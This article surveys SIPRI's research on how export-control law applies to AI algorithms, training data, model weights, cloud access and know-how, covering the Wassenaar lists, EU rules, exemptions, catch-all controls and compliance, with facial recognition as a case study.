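# SIPRI's research on export controls for artificial intelligence

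## SIPRI, export controls and the institute's work on AI

Export controls are laws that require companies, universities and individuals to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or information abroad. They are mainly meant to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from people who would misuse them. Since 2019, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have studied how these laws apply to artificial intelligence. Governments designed the controls largely for equipment with measurable properties, so it is not obvious where a set of labelled images or a trained model fits.

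SIPRI is an independent institute in Stockholm that has studied conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament since 1966. It works from open sources and is best known for its yearly figures on arms transfers and military spending. It cooperates closely with the United Nations and the European Union, according to the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's profile *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*. SIPRI's Governing Board disclaims responsibility for the views in the institute's publications, according to a notice at the front of *Bio Plus X* (2019), by Kolja Brockmann, Sibylle Bauer and Vincent Boulanin, so those views are the individual writers' own.

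Most of SIPRI's work on AI and export licences comes from its Dual-Use and Arms Trade Control Programme, which Mark Bromley directs. The programme studies how states control the international movement of military products and of items with both civilian and military uses. It also trains officials, and SIPRI's *Dual–use and arms trade control* lists projects to strengthen national control systems in EU member states, South East Europe, the Middle East, Africa and South East Asia. Boulanin, who co-wrote the first two reports relevant to export controls, heads a separate programme on autonomous weapons and the military use of AI more broadly.

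Kolja Brockmann is SIPRI's main author on export controls for AI. He was an intern at the German export licensing authority before working at SIPRI from 2017 to 2022. Since 2023 he has been an independent consultant based in Germany, and his SIPRI staff profile lists him as a non-resident senior researcher. He therefore wrote his most recent piece on AI for the institute as an outside contributor.

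### Licences, dual-use items and control lists

An export licence is a government's permission for a transfer. The exporter applies to the national licensing authority, describing the item, naming the recipient (the "end user") and stating what the recipient will do with it (the "end use"). Sometimes the recipient or its government adds a written assurance. Officials assess the application, partly using intelligence reports on the destination, and grant or refuse the licence. For less sensitive trade, many states issue general licences, which let an exporter ship several items to several destinations without applying each time.

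Reviewing licence applications takes staff and time. In SIPRI's *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (December 2025), Brockmann and Lauriane Héau write that in most states the authorities' resources have not grown with the demands on them, and that processing times have lengthened as a result. A broad new control therefore adds work and delay even when most applications under it are approved.

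A licence requirement can apply to information as well as objects. In an extreme example of this ordinary principle, the Dutch licensing authority applied export controls in 2012 to a scientific paper on how a dangerous strain of bird flu spreads among mammals. The scientist challenged this in court and lost, though he eventually applied for a licence and received one. Brockmann and colleagues, who describe the case, thought it was the only court case of its kind in Europe and probably in the world.

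A dual-use item is a good, a piece of software or a body of technical information that has both civilian and military uses. Read literally, this definition covers a large part of modern industry, including spreadsheets, so it does not alone create a duty to get a licence. For most exports, that duty comes from a control list, which is a catalogue of items described by technical parameters. An exporter must compare its product with the entries, a step practitioners call classification, and needs a licence if the product matches one.

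Export controls on drones depend heavily on technical parameters. When Brockmann and colleagues wrote in 2019, the international control list for missile technology included large uncrewed aircraft but not the small commercial drones that hobbyists fly. A small drone could still need a licence if someone meant to use it to deliver a biological agent, under a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items depending on their intended use or user. AI makes the problem harder because the same model may be used in a shop's security camera and in a military surveillance system.

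Export controls also differ from trade sanctions, although governments have blurred the two. In a SIPRI backgrounder of June 2026, Bromley and his colleague Giovanna Maletta explain that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared security aims, whereas sanctions target one state or end user to change its behaviour. Under export controls, an exporter must apply for a licence even to sell to a friendly buyer, though it may get one quickly.

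### The four regimes and the consensus rule

States are free to decide what goes on their own control lists, but Bromley and Maletta point to some obligations under the Geneva Conventions and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. To keep these lists consistent, supplier states coordinate them in four groups, the multilateral export control regimes.

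| Regime | Founded | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear-related equipment, materials and technology |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items that could help make chemical or biological weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related dual-use items |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items |

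The regimes are informal. Their members agree on guidelines and lists, share experience and discuss new technology, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. Many non-member states also copy the lists.

Of the four export control regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement matters most for AI. The other three deal with weapons of mass destruction, so AI concerns them where it could help someone build or deliver such a weapon. Most of the uses that SIPRI discusses are conventional, such as target selection, surveillance and intelligence work. SIPRI's *The Militarization of Technology* (Bromley and Maletta, November 2025) calls Wassenaar the most relevant regime for military and security equipment and its components. Wassenaar keeps a munitions list and a list of dual-use items that are "major or key elements" in building or improving military capabilities. Both lists include software and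 "technology", the legal term for specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so they can cover some AI without naming it.

Wassenaar's guidelines, however, advise against putting materials and components in general commercial use on the dual-use list. A control on all image recognition software, for example, would conflict with that advice.

All 42 participating states must agree to any change to a list. One state proposes a new entry, and the others negotiate over its wording. A single government can therefore block a control that the other 41 want, and Russia, which is a member, has done so. The process is slow even without a veto. Bromley and Maletta defend some of the slowness because drafters often need long negotiations to find wording that clearly separates the items that need a licence from those that do not. Vague wording would leave exporters guessing. But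 AI changes quickly, and a parameter that took years to negotiate may be out of date by the time it is adopted.

Participating states agree the Wassenaar control lists by consensus and must then write them into their own law to give them legal force. For dual-use items, the European Union does this once for all its members. Annex I of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, in force since September 2021, contains the EU dual-use list. The European Commission updates the annex each year to match what the export control regimes have agreed, and the new entries then bind exporters, including software companies, in every member state. The regulation does not cover military items, which member states license for export under national law.

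National authorities still decide on applications and interpret the entries on the common list. In a SIPRI backgrounder of March 2026, Brockmann notes that states interpret some key terms differently, so the same rule is stricter in some countries than in others.

Until 2025, the EU's annual update only followed the regimes. The update that the EU adopted in September 2025 took effect in November and was the first to include items from outside the regimes' lists, such as quantum computers and some semiconductor technology. All EU member states had wanted these controls, but Wassenaar had not been able to adopt them. The EU can evidently act without Wassenaar when its own members agree.

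The United States also generally waits for a regime to list a dual-use item before adding it to its national list, but it is more willing to act alone. Its restrictions on sending advanced chips to China, the best-known export controls connected with AI, often went further than the regimes' lists. Bromley and Maletta date the start of this policy to 2018 and worry that controls against particular countries weaken trust in the shared system, especially when governments trade them away in tariff talks. SIPRI's papers on AI and export controls mostly cover software, data and know-how rather than chips.

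### The publications, from 2019 to 2026

The sequence begins with *Bio Plus X*, which SIPRI released on 14 March 2019, the date of its press release, *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons* (2019). The German Federal Foreign Office funded the report, which examined how 3D printing, AI and robotics might make biological weapons easier to develop, produce or use, and whether existing treaties and controls could address the risks. The report argued that most people still lacked the expertise to use any of these technologies to build such a weapon.

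That judgement about expertise reflects the AI of 2019. The report's remarks on export controls have held up better because they rest on how the technology spreads rather than on what it could do then. Brockmann and colleagues observed that civilian companies were driving development, that much of the technology was digital information and easy to transfer, and that it was changing too fast for technical parameters to last. All three points recur in the later work.

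In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (November 2020), Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards turned from governments to AI developers. They asked whether "responsible research and innovation", in which developers try to foresee and reduce the harms of their own work, could lower the risks of military AI. They treated export controls as something to build on, since companies and universities that export sensitive items already have procedures for checking what they send and to whom.

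Brockmann's chapter "Applying Export Controls to AI" followed in 2022 in *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence*, a Springer volume that Thomas Reinhold and Niklas Schörnig edited outside SIPRI. In it, Brockmann asked how much AI the existing control lists already cover and what new controls states might add.

In *The Militarization of Technology*, Bromley and Maletta focus on misuse. They note that arms manufacturers once developed technology that later found civilian uses, but since the 1990s have increasingly taken technology, including AI, from civilian companies. Using facial recognition as a case study, they examine whether export controls can keep such technology from the wrong users once it is part of military and security equipment.

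Brockmann's backgrounder, "Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models", addresses the narrowest question in the series, which is when export controls apply to each of those three things. SIPRI published it on 25 March 2026, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter's *Issue #62* (2026), a bulletin on export control law from the University of Liège. It is a short commentary based on the legal definitions and the way developers build AI systems. It does not survey licensing decisions, so it is better evidence of what the rules could cover than of how authorities apply them.

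SIPRI wrote both the 2025 paper and the March 2026 backgrounder for a project on the militarization of technology, led by Privacy International, a group that campaigns on surveillance, and funded by Luminate, a philanthropic foundation. SIPRI (2025) discloses this on its first page, and the backgrounder carries a similar note. The connection may help to explain why these two pieces discuss surveillance and human rights at such length, whereas *Bio Plus X* was about weapons proliferation. It does not seem to have led to a campaigner's conclusion. Bromley and Maletta devote much of their paper to the limits of export controls, and Brockmann warns that controls on all widely applicable models and data would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

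SIPRI also studies how licensing authorities could use AI. Brockmann and Héau, for instance, propose using it to check how exporters have classified their products. This work is separate from the question of whether AI itself needs a licence.

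## How existing control lists apply to algorithms, training data and models

An AI product that is not named on any control list may still need an export licence because of its link to a listed item or because of what the buyer will do with it. In a SIPRI backgrounder of March 2026, Brockmann examines the legal tests and concludes that algorithms, training data and models can all fall under existing controls, as software or as technology. He adds that the rules are open to interpretation and that many states are unsure how to apply them.

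### What the lists name

The EU dual-use list has ten categories of goods, each with a section for software and a section for technology. Munitions lists instead give software and technology their own entries, ML21 and ML22. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) and the EU Common Military List word these two entries almost identically. The quotations below follow the EU edition that the Council of the European Union (2025) issued in February 2025. Both lists have since been updated, the EU's on 23 February 2026, according to the European Commission, and Wassenaar's in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

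In export control law, software means one or more programs, and a program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in a form that a computer can execute. Technology is the "specific information" needed to develop, produce or use a product. It can be technical assistance, such as training and consulting, or technical data, such as blueprints, diagrams, models, formulae and tables. Brockmann quotes a version of these examples that omits algorithms, and infers that AI algorithms could "conceivably" count as technology. The current EU lists include the word "algorithms", so this inference is better supported than he suggests. The word "models" is weaker evidence that trained neural networks are covered, because alongside blueprints and diagrams it probably means engineering models. A trained network would still have to be specific information needed to develop, produce or use a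 product.

"Development" covers every stage before serial production, including design and prototype testing. Engineers normally train a model during those stages, so training data for a military system can be development technology.

ML21 names several kinds of military software, including software for simulating weapon systems or military operations, for command and intelligence applications, and for offensive cyber operations. None of these entries mentions AI, but they can cover AI systems. A model that helps a headquarters choose targets would probably match the command entry if its makers specially designed it both for military use and for that application. The entry for software that determines the effects of weapons has no such design condition, so under its wording a model that predicts blast damage could need a licence regardless of who built it or why.

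### Links to a listed item

If no entry names a piece of software, the exporter must check whether it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. ML21.a covers software specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed military equipment. Brockmann gives the example of software that meets this test by enabling a specific function in a controlled item or by letting the item reach specific technical parameters.

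"Specially designed" is one of the terms that states interpret differently, partly because of how the EU military list is drafted. Defined terms in the list appear in double quotation marks, and all other words have their dictionary meaning unless an entry defines them locally. "Specially designed" has no quotation marks in ML21, so officials in two countries can reasonably disagree about whether it covers an image recognition program that engineers adapted slightly for a missile.

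ML21 also covers some software with a less direct link to a weapon, including software specially designed for developing other listed software. This could include a tool written to prepare data for a military model. ML21.c covers any software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment, such as a recognition model that turns an ordinary camera drone into a targeting system. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) adds an entry, ML21.d, for any other software specially designed or modified for military use, so a British exporter of military AI may need a licence even if the software has no link to listed equipment.

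ML22 applies a different test to technology, covering only what is "required" for developing, producing, operating or maintaining a listed item. The dual-use list has a similar rule for listed goods. "Required" refers only to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". Information that is merely useful does not qualify. For example, an optics textbook may help an engineer build a military sight, but it does not give the sight its controlled performance.

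Technology can meet this test even if it also has civilian uses. The definition allows different products to share "required" technology. Under a note to ML22, such technology stays under control even when it also applies to an unlisted item, so a company cannot avoid the licence requirement just by finding a civilian customer for the same data.

### Exemptions

Brockmann writes that software is generally exempt if it is in the public domain or generally available through retail, and that technology is exempt if it is in the public domain or is basic scientific research. This is a fair summary of the dual-use rules, but on the munitions list the exemptions are in a note to ML22, and ML21 has no equivalent. The table combines the EU military list with the dual-use list in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025).

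| Exemption | Dual-use software | Dual-use technology | Military software (ML21) | Military technology (ML22) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the public domain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Basic scientific research | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Generally available at retail | Yes, except information security software | No | No | No |
| Minimum information for a patent application | No | Yes | No | Yes |

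The dual-use columns describe Categories 1 to 9. Category 0, for nuclear items, has its own notes, which exempt public-domain technology but not public-domain software.

"In the public domain" means "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as such a restriction. Basic scientific research is done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A paper on why neural networks generalise would fit this definition more easily than one on recognising ships from a drone. The retail exemption requires that a product be sold from stock without restriction and that users can install it without substantial help from the supplier. A shrink-wrapped photo program qualifies, but a model that the seller's engineers must integrate into the customer's system probably does not.

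### Catch-all controls

Brockmann describes two situations in which a catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted product. One is an end use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, wherever the buyer is. The other is a military end use in a destination under a United Nations arms embargo.

Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821 applies where the EU or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe has imposed an arms embargo, as well as where the UN has. It therefore covers Russia, which is under an EU arms embargo but can veto a UN one. Member states also refer to the article in their own legislation. Bulgaria's export control act, for instance, requires a licence for unlisted items when the conditions of Article 4 or certain other articles are met, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

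Even with the wider set of embargoes, the military catch-all has a large gap. Military use does not trigger it when a company sells an unlisted model to the army of a country that is not under embargo. SIPRI's publications discuss wider catch-alls, among other changes.

### Brockmann's approach to the parts of an AI system

Applying these tests to AI is difficult because developers assemble a system from parts with very different histories. In the SIPRI backgrounder, Brockmann suggests looking for evidence at each stage of development, as developers define the model's purpose, collect and prepare data, choose a learning method, and then train the model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Components closer to the finished system usually provide more evidence of its purpose.

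Developers share basic machine-learning algorithms widely and use them in all kinds of products, so Brockmann thinks that in most cases they would fail the "required" test even if the finished model needed a licence. The conclusion seems right, but a better reason for it is that a general learning algorithm is not peculiarly responsible for any one controlled function. The same algorithm could train a network to recognise tanks or tumours, depending on the data. Wide use is not quite the legal reason, since different products can share "required" technology.

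Training data can show more intent. Brockmann argues that raw data does little by itself, but that developers select, structure, label and augment it to get the results they want. Each step can bring the data set closer to the goals of the planned model. For example, a set of aerial photographs has many possible uses, but far fewer once someone has outlined every air-defence radar in it and labelled each one by type.

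Brockmann makes an exception for learning methods that use large amounts of unlabelled data. This exception is broad because it covers large language models, whose developers do most of their initial training on unlabelled text. An exporter or official can infer little about the purpose of such a model from that text.

An exporter can examine what a trained model does. Brockmann proposes using the characteristics a model gains from data preparation and training to judge how far it enables a controlled item's technical parameters, and whether it enables tasks with a high potential for misuse, such as violations of human rights or the laws of war. However, potential for misuse is not part of either the "specially designed" or the "required" test. It is more relevant to whether officials should grant a licence than to whether the exporter needs one.

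According to Brockmann, many arms producers collect and label their own training data or commission proprietary sets, which helps the authorities by leaving evidence of what the data is for. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a similar view of purpose-built AI under US rules. It lists highly application-specific software, trained algorithms and militarily sensitive data sets as useful targets that existing controls already cover.

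### An illustration: a sight that recognises armoured vehicles

Suppose a company in an EU member state makes a weapon sight that picks out armoured vehicles for a gunner. ML5 covers weapon sights and target acquisition and recognition equipment if they are specially designed for military use, so exporting the sight requires a licence. The company also wants to send three files to a partner outside the EU: the code for an openly published vision architecture, 50,000 infrared images labelled by vehicle type, and a model trained on those images to run in the sight. The answers below are inferences from the lists' wording, which a national authority might read differently.

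The architecture is a design for an untrained neural network. Its developers did not design it for the sight, so the code fails the "specially designed" test. As technology it fails the "required" test, because it is not peculiarly responsible for recognising armoured vehicles, and the public-domain exemption would apply anyway. The company can probably send it without a licence. That could change if the company's engineers rewrote the code to work with the sight's infrared sensor, since ML21.a also covers software "modified" for listed equipment.

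The labelled images are information for developing the sight. They are not software, because they contain no instructions for a computer. They probably meet the "required" test if they are what enables the sight to tell a tank from a lorry. The case would be weaker if the company had merely downloaded public photographs labelled "tank".

The images might also fall under ML17.f, a less familiar entry that covers "libraries" specially designed or modified for military use with listed equipment. The munitions lists define a library as "a collection of technical information, reference to which may enhance the performance" of a system. This definition fits a database of vehicle signatures that the sight searches in the field. It fits training images less well because the finished model does not normally retrieve them, though an authority could still argue that engineers refer to them to improve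 the sight.

The trained model is the easiest file to classify. The company made it to operate listed equipment, so it falls under ML21.a as specially designed software. If the partner instead wanted it for an unlisted commercial camera, and the company adapted it to give that camera the sight's military function, ML21.c would probably apply.

### Cases that fit the tests less well

The sight is a convenient example because one company built the model for one listed product. Brockmann acknowledges that his approach does not replace a traditional assessment of the item, and that sensitive military systems may use off-the-shelf models made for many purposes, but he does not work through such cases. The following analysis is an interpretation of the legal texts, and SIPRI's authors have not endorsed it.

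Deciding whether a model is software or technology is difficult, and Brockmann allows for both. A trained model usually consists of a large file of weights and a smaller program that runs them. The program is clearly software. The weights are numbers rather than instructions and look more like technical data, although they do nothing useful until a program runs them. The UK government already splits some products in a similar way by putting the source code of software under ML22 of its military list.

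Whether model weights are classified as software or technology can decide whether the exporter needs a licence. Suppose a firm trains an infrared model to count wild animals, and the model later proves to be what gives a military sight its recognition ability. The model would fall outside ML21 because nobody designed or modified it for the sight. It might still fall under ML22, because technology can be "required" for a military item while also serving a civilian one. By contrast, ML21.a covers a model specially designed to schedule a tank's maintenance, but that model probably contributes nothing to the tank's controlled characteristics and so would fail ML22's "required" test. Until authorities say how they classify weights, a careful exporter has to apply both tests.

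Whether weights count as software or technology also matters when they are published openly, because the exemptions differ. Weights that anyone may download and pass on seem to meet the definition of "in the public domain". For models on the dual-use list, the public-domain exemption covers both software and technology, except nuclear software. For military models, it covers only technology, because ML21, the software entry, has no such exemption. If a company published the weights of its armoured-vehicle model, they could therefore be exempt as technology but still controlled as software.

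Some "open" licences forbid certain uses or users. If such a licence still lets everyone pass the weights on, its restrictions may concern use and not dissemination, and the exemption could still apply. A licence that bars redistribution to particular people is harder to reconcile with the definition. The exemption also refers to material that "has been made available", and a model is not yet available when its developer first uploads it. The Dutch authority's treatment of the bird flu paper in 2012 shows that an intention to publish does not always remove the need for an export licence.

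General models later adapted for military use are the hardest case. They can be adapted by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised data set. If an arms company fine-tunes a general vision model to guide a listed missile, the resulting model is software "modified" for that missile, and the fine-tuning data may be "required" technology. The original model meets neither test. Its developer did not design it for a weapon, and its weights are responsible for thousands of functions, so it is hard to call them "peculiarly responsible" for this one.

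This result is awkward because most of the military system's ability may come from the original model. Both tests concern a product's design and its specific contribution to a listed item, and neither sets a general capability threshold. The list can therefore cover a weak model built for an old artillery sight but not a much more capable general model. If the buyer fine-tunes the model in its own country, only the uncontrolled original is exported.

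It is also unclear how small a change would count as a modification. A customer may adapt a language model without changing its weights, by writing detailed instructions or connecting it to a military database. For some entries in ML17, though not for ML21, the Wassenaar Arrangement defines "modified" as any change that gives a non-military item military capabilities equivalent to those of a specially designed one. If authorities applied that definition to ML21, new instructions could count as a modification. If they counted only changes to the software itself, the customer's system might not need a licence.

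Catch-all controls can apply to the original model because they do not depend on its design. In CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf propose using existing US catch-all rules against the misuse of AI, including large language models, in weapons development or on the battlefield, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Catch-All Rules as Solution to AI Export Controls*. This approach avoids having to decide in advance which general models are dangerous. But someone has to know or suspect the end use before the export, and a developer that offers its weights for free download usually does not know who is taking them.

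## Controlling electronic transfers, cloud access and know-how

An engineer can email an AI model abroad or upload it to a foreign server without passing any checkpoint, so the authorities may never learn that it has left the country, even when it clearly needs an export licence. An export without a physical shipment is called an intangible transfer. In his March 2026 backgrounder for SIPRI, Brockmann writes that AI algorithms, training data and models are almost always exported this way, and that national authorities have much less visibility of these transfers than of physical shipments.

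Wassenaar's members agreed in 2001 that national laws should permit controls on listed software and technology regardless of how they are transferred. In another, weaker understanding, the members expect governments to control intangible technology only "as far as the scope of their legislation will allow".

*The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018) compares such commitments with practice in EU member states. The US State Department funded the study, which draws on earlier research and on interviews and correspondence with licensing authorities and with export control officers at companies, universities and research institutes. Bromley and Maletta also discussed a draft with practitioners at a two-day workshop. The study is good evidence of what officials and compliance staff find difficult, but it cannot show how often illegal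 transfers happen. The EU also replaced its dual-use regulation in 2021, so some of the law has changed.

Bromley and Maletta found that people often blame intangible transfers for problems that affect all technology controls. For example, it is just as hard to tell whether a manual contains controlled technology when it is sent by post as when it is sent by email. But an electronic transfer may leave no clear physical trace, which makes it harder for officials to stop an illegal export or prove one afterwards.

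### One model on a foreign server

Suppose a company in Munich trains a model for a controlled spyware product, and the model is on the dual-use list as specially designed software. A police force outside the EU wants to use it. If the company emails the model to the police, it has exported the model and needs a licence. It is less clear whether the company needs a licence if it keeps the model on a cloud server and lets the police use it over the internet.

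The industry calls this arrangement software as a service. In a SIPRI backgrounder of February 2025 on spyware sold in this way, Brockmann and Héau identify four steps that might each count as an export:

- The company uploads the software to the server.
- The company grants the customer access.
- The cloud provider's staff may gain access when they maintain the system.
- The customer downloads the data that the software has gathered.

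Brockmann and Héau wrote about surveillance tools, not AI models in general, but a company that sells access to any hosted model follows much the same steps. The police in this example download only results, and the model stays on the server.

To decide whether an export has taken place, an authority may need to know where the server, company, cloud provider and customer are. It may also need to know who really controlled access, and whether the company made the software available to the provider, the customer or both. States can still reach different answers from the same facts. The table combines Brockmann and Héau's account with details that Bromley and Maletta took from official guidance and national officials. Some of those details may have changed since 2018.

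| State | Uploading the model to a server abroad | Letting a customer abroad use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Needs a licence if the server is outside the EU | May need a separate licence, as an export or as brokering |
| United Kingdom | Needs no licence in itself | Counts as an export |
| Netherlands | Generally needs no licence if the server is secure | Counts as an export |
| United States | Not in itself an export if encryption keeps the cloud provider out | Not in itself an export on the same condition |

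The German position comes from guidance by the licensing authority, BAFA. The Dutch authorities can still restrict the server's location for military items and particularly sensitive dual-use items. The US exemption covers only unclassified software, and it does not apply if the recipient is on the US list of restricted parties or the server is in a country under an arms embargo.

Even if the Munich company had no foreign customer and stored the model in Zurich only for its own engineers in Munich, it would need a German licence for the upload. Under the British approach, it would not need one provided nobody abroad could open the file. The German rule lets officials intervene before any customer gets access, but it also makes companies apply for licences just to store their own files. The British rule matches the risk more closely, but it depends on knowing who is logging in and from where.

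Industry prefers the American approach of requiring encryption instead of a licence. Brockmann and Héau worry that this approach draws attention away from who the customer is and what the customer does with the software, and that it could make investigations harder. A British official told Bromley and Maletta that encryption was no substitute for complying with export controls. A server normally has to decrypt an AI model's weights to run it, so end-to-end encryption suits stored files better than a model in use. Italian law seems more useful here, as it requires exporters who use cloud systems to have secure, trackable access procedures and to be able to report who gained access.

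A company may not know where its files are, because cloud providers move data between servers according to demand and cost. Lawyers advise exporters to negotiate contracts that limit storage locations, deny access to the provider's system administrators and give the exporter a right to audit. According to Bromley and Maletta, providers are often unable or unwilling to give these assurances, and most leave responsibility for compliance with the customer.

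States also differ in how they treat ordinary email. Some consider that an employee who opens a message containing controlled technology while abroad has exported that technology. Others see no breach as long as the employee does not share the contents with anyone there.

There is little evidence that companies respond to such differences by moving to more lenient countries. In 2014 Germany reportedly required the spyware company Gamma International to apply for a separate licence for each export. Until April 2016 Italy reportedly let a competitor, Hacking Team, use a general licence covering several years and destinations. Gamma's parent group later reportedly moved its spyware work to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, while Hacking Team stayed in Italy. Bromley and Maletta say it is extremely difficult to tell how much licensing influenced these decisions, because governments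 publish so little about the licences they grant.

Brockmann and Héau think states are unlikely to harmonise their rules soon, even within the EU. They ask each government to explain its own interpretation, and they saw an opportunity in the common guidelines on intangible transfers that the EU was drafting in early 2025. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, still listed the lack of guidance as one of the limits on using export controls against hacking tools. They wrote for supporters of the Pall Mall Process, which France and the United Kingdom launched in 2024 to curb the spread and irresponsible use of such tools.

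A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule controls remote computing through the hardware, whereas the European rules above concern access to controlled software. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

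### Know-how

Know-how is the knowledge people gain from experience, such as how to clean a data set or why a training run failed. Export control law treats passing it on as technical assistance. An engineer can provide this assistance at a customer's site, in a joint research project or after taking a job abroad.

Bromley and Maletta conclude from past weapons programmes that software and technical data often have limited effect without know-how, and that both are less useful without physical goods. One of their examples is China's effort to build jet engines. In the 1970s Xian Aero-Engine approached Rolls-Royce to buy the Spey Mk 202 engine and assemble it locally, hoping eventually to reverse-engineer it and manufacture its own version. Xian gained valuable insights, and its British partners offered training and assistance. But the production run was small and Xian was reluctant to tell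 the British what it was doing, so it could not make full use of their help and failed to master the technology.

AI fits this pattern only partly. Training data and code are somewhat like engine drawings, because the recipient needs skilled staff to turn them into a working system. But anyone with suitable computers can run an exact copy of a finished model, although adapting it may still take skill. Bromley and Maletta note that "black box" technologies have reduced the need for know-how even in nuclear weapons work, where computers now do calculations that people once did by hand. A trained model is arguably another black box. The engine case therefore supports controlling technical assistance as well as data, but it is weak evidence that a stolen model would be little use without its engineers.

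In 2018, EU law had gaps in its controls on know-how. The dual-use regulation then in force covered technology shared orally only when someone described it over the telephone. A separate measure from 2000 required controls on technical assistance that people from the EU gave abroad for weapons of mass destruction, and called on states to consider similar controls for military uses in embargoed countries. The 2021 regulation brought technical assistance into the main dual-use rules, but requires a licence for it only when the end use is one that triggers the catch-all control.

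In 2018, neither EU measure applied when a university taught a foreign student in the university's own country. Some states filled this gap with export controls. German guidance, for instance, lists supervising graduate and doctoral students as a possible transfer of technical assistance. The United States treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil as a "deemed export".

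Other states screen students and researchers. The United Kingdom required many foreign postgraduates to obtain a certificate before studying subjects relevant to weapons of mass destruction. France required a security clearance for work in protected research sectors, regardless of nationality. Dutch courts, however, held that screening students by nationality was discriminatory unless an international obligation, such as UN sanctions on North Korea, required it.

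Joint research is harder to license than a sale because the partners exchange know-how as they work. Researchers often cannot state the value or end use of their technology when they apply for a license, since it may have several uses. An AI laboratory that develops a general vision method with a foreign university would have the same difficulty. Héau (2025) describes governments' continuing efforts to find other ways to safeguard research in critical technologies with potential military applications.

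### Enforcement and compliance

Because border checks reveal so little, investigators have to examine the exporter's own records. Brockmann's 2026 backgrounder gives the example of specialised audits that use digital forensics (recovering and analysing evidence from computers) to detect and prove violations. For a hosted model, useful evidence would probably include access logs, copies of the weights and users' account details.

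Dutch customs authorities, however, doubted that they could check whether companies were meeting security requirements for cloud data, or detect a company that was generating false data. Bromley and Maletta are more hopeful about ordinary investigative methods. Contracts, internal messages and payments can point to an illegal electronic transfer, and experts who travel abroad to give assistance often take documents with them. These methods work only once officials have a reason to suspect someone, so they are less likely to uncover a transfer that nobody has reported.

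Authorities therefore depend heavily on exporters to police themselves, usually through an internal compliance programme, a set of procedures for checking that the organisation's exports are lawful. An AI company's programme would need to classify models and data sets before staff share them, restrict who can open or copy them, and record each transfer. Bromley and Maletta also suggest checklists for business trips and a set procedure for publishing sensitive findings. Some exporters use software that tags keywords to trace emails containing controlled data. Staff still need training, because an employee who does not know that a data set needs a licence may put part of it in a conference presentation.

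Compliance can be expensive. A company may have to record every email, upload and download that involves controlled technology. If it uses American technology, US rules may also require it to track the nationalities of its employees and subcontractors. A large arms manufacturer can employ specialists for this, but a small AI company may not have anyone responsible for exports. Brockmann warns that some companies and researchers do not realise they may be exporters.

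Before Boulanin and colleagues proposed in 2020 to build on exporters' compliance systems, Bromley and Maletta had made a similar case for combining export control guidance with advice on preventing misuse, so that researchers could see where the two overlap and diverge. They cited 2017 guidelines from Ghent University and its partners that cover both subjects, and argued that the two goals can "complement and reinforce each other".

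The idea seems workable for AI. A laboratory that reviews a model for possible misuse has to ask who might use it and for what, and a catch-all control depends on the same information. Compliance staff already know how to screen customers. But a misuse review and an export control review can lead to different conclusions. Many general models need no licence, and a company could mistake that for a finding that the model is safe to supply.

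Bromley and Maletta also describe the obstacles governments face in reaching researchers. Academic culture values the free exchange of ideas, few scientists have training in export controls, and some universities have not responded when officials tried to contact them. Authorities also lose their contacts when university managers change jobs. Governments had similar trouble reaching do-it-yourself biologists, who work outside established institutions. Volunteers who develop open-source AI may be just as hard to reach, since many have no employer or compliance office to check what they upload.

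## Proposals for new controls and the case against broad ones

SIPRI's researchers have examined facial recognition more closely than any other AI technology as a candidate for new export controls. In *The Militarization of Technology*, Bromley and Maletta ask how far existing rules cover it and what governments could add. They rely on press reports, NGO investigations and companies' marketing for its military and police uses, so the paper is better evidence about the law than about how common misuse is.

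Facial recognition tools can detect a face in an image, estimate features such as gender, or compare faces to identify someone. Comparison works better when the person cooperates, as in unlocking a phone, than when a camera picks faces out of a distant crowd. Civilian companies have made most of the advances since the 2000s, and militaries reportedly use some of their technology. Corsight AI, an Israeli company, markets its systems to banks and shops, while the Israeli military reportedly uses the company's technology in Gaza to identify people in crowds and drone footage. In 2023 the US military reportedly hired RealNetworks to adapt its SAFR software for a small autonomous drone.

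Critics fear wrongful arrests and the repression of minorities such as the Uyghurs in China. In war, dust and poor light make errors more likely, and an error could lead soldiers to treat a civilian as a combatant.

### What current rules catch

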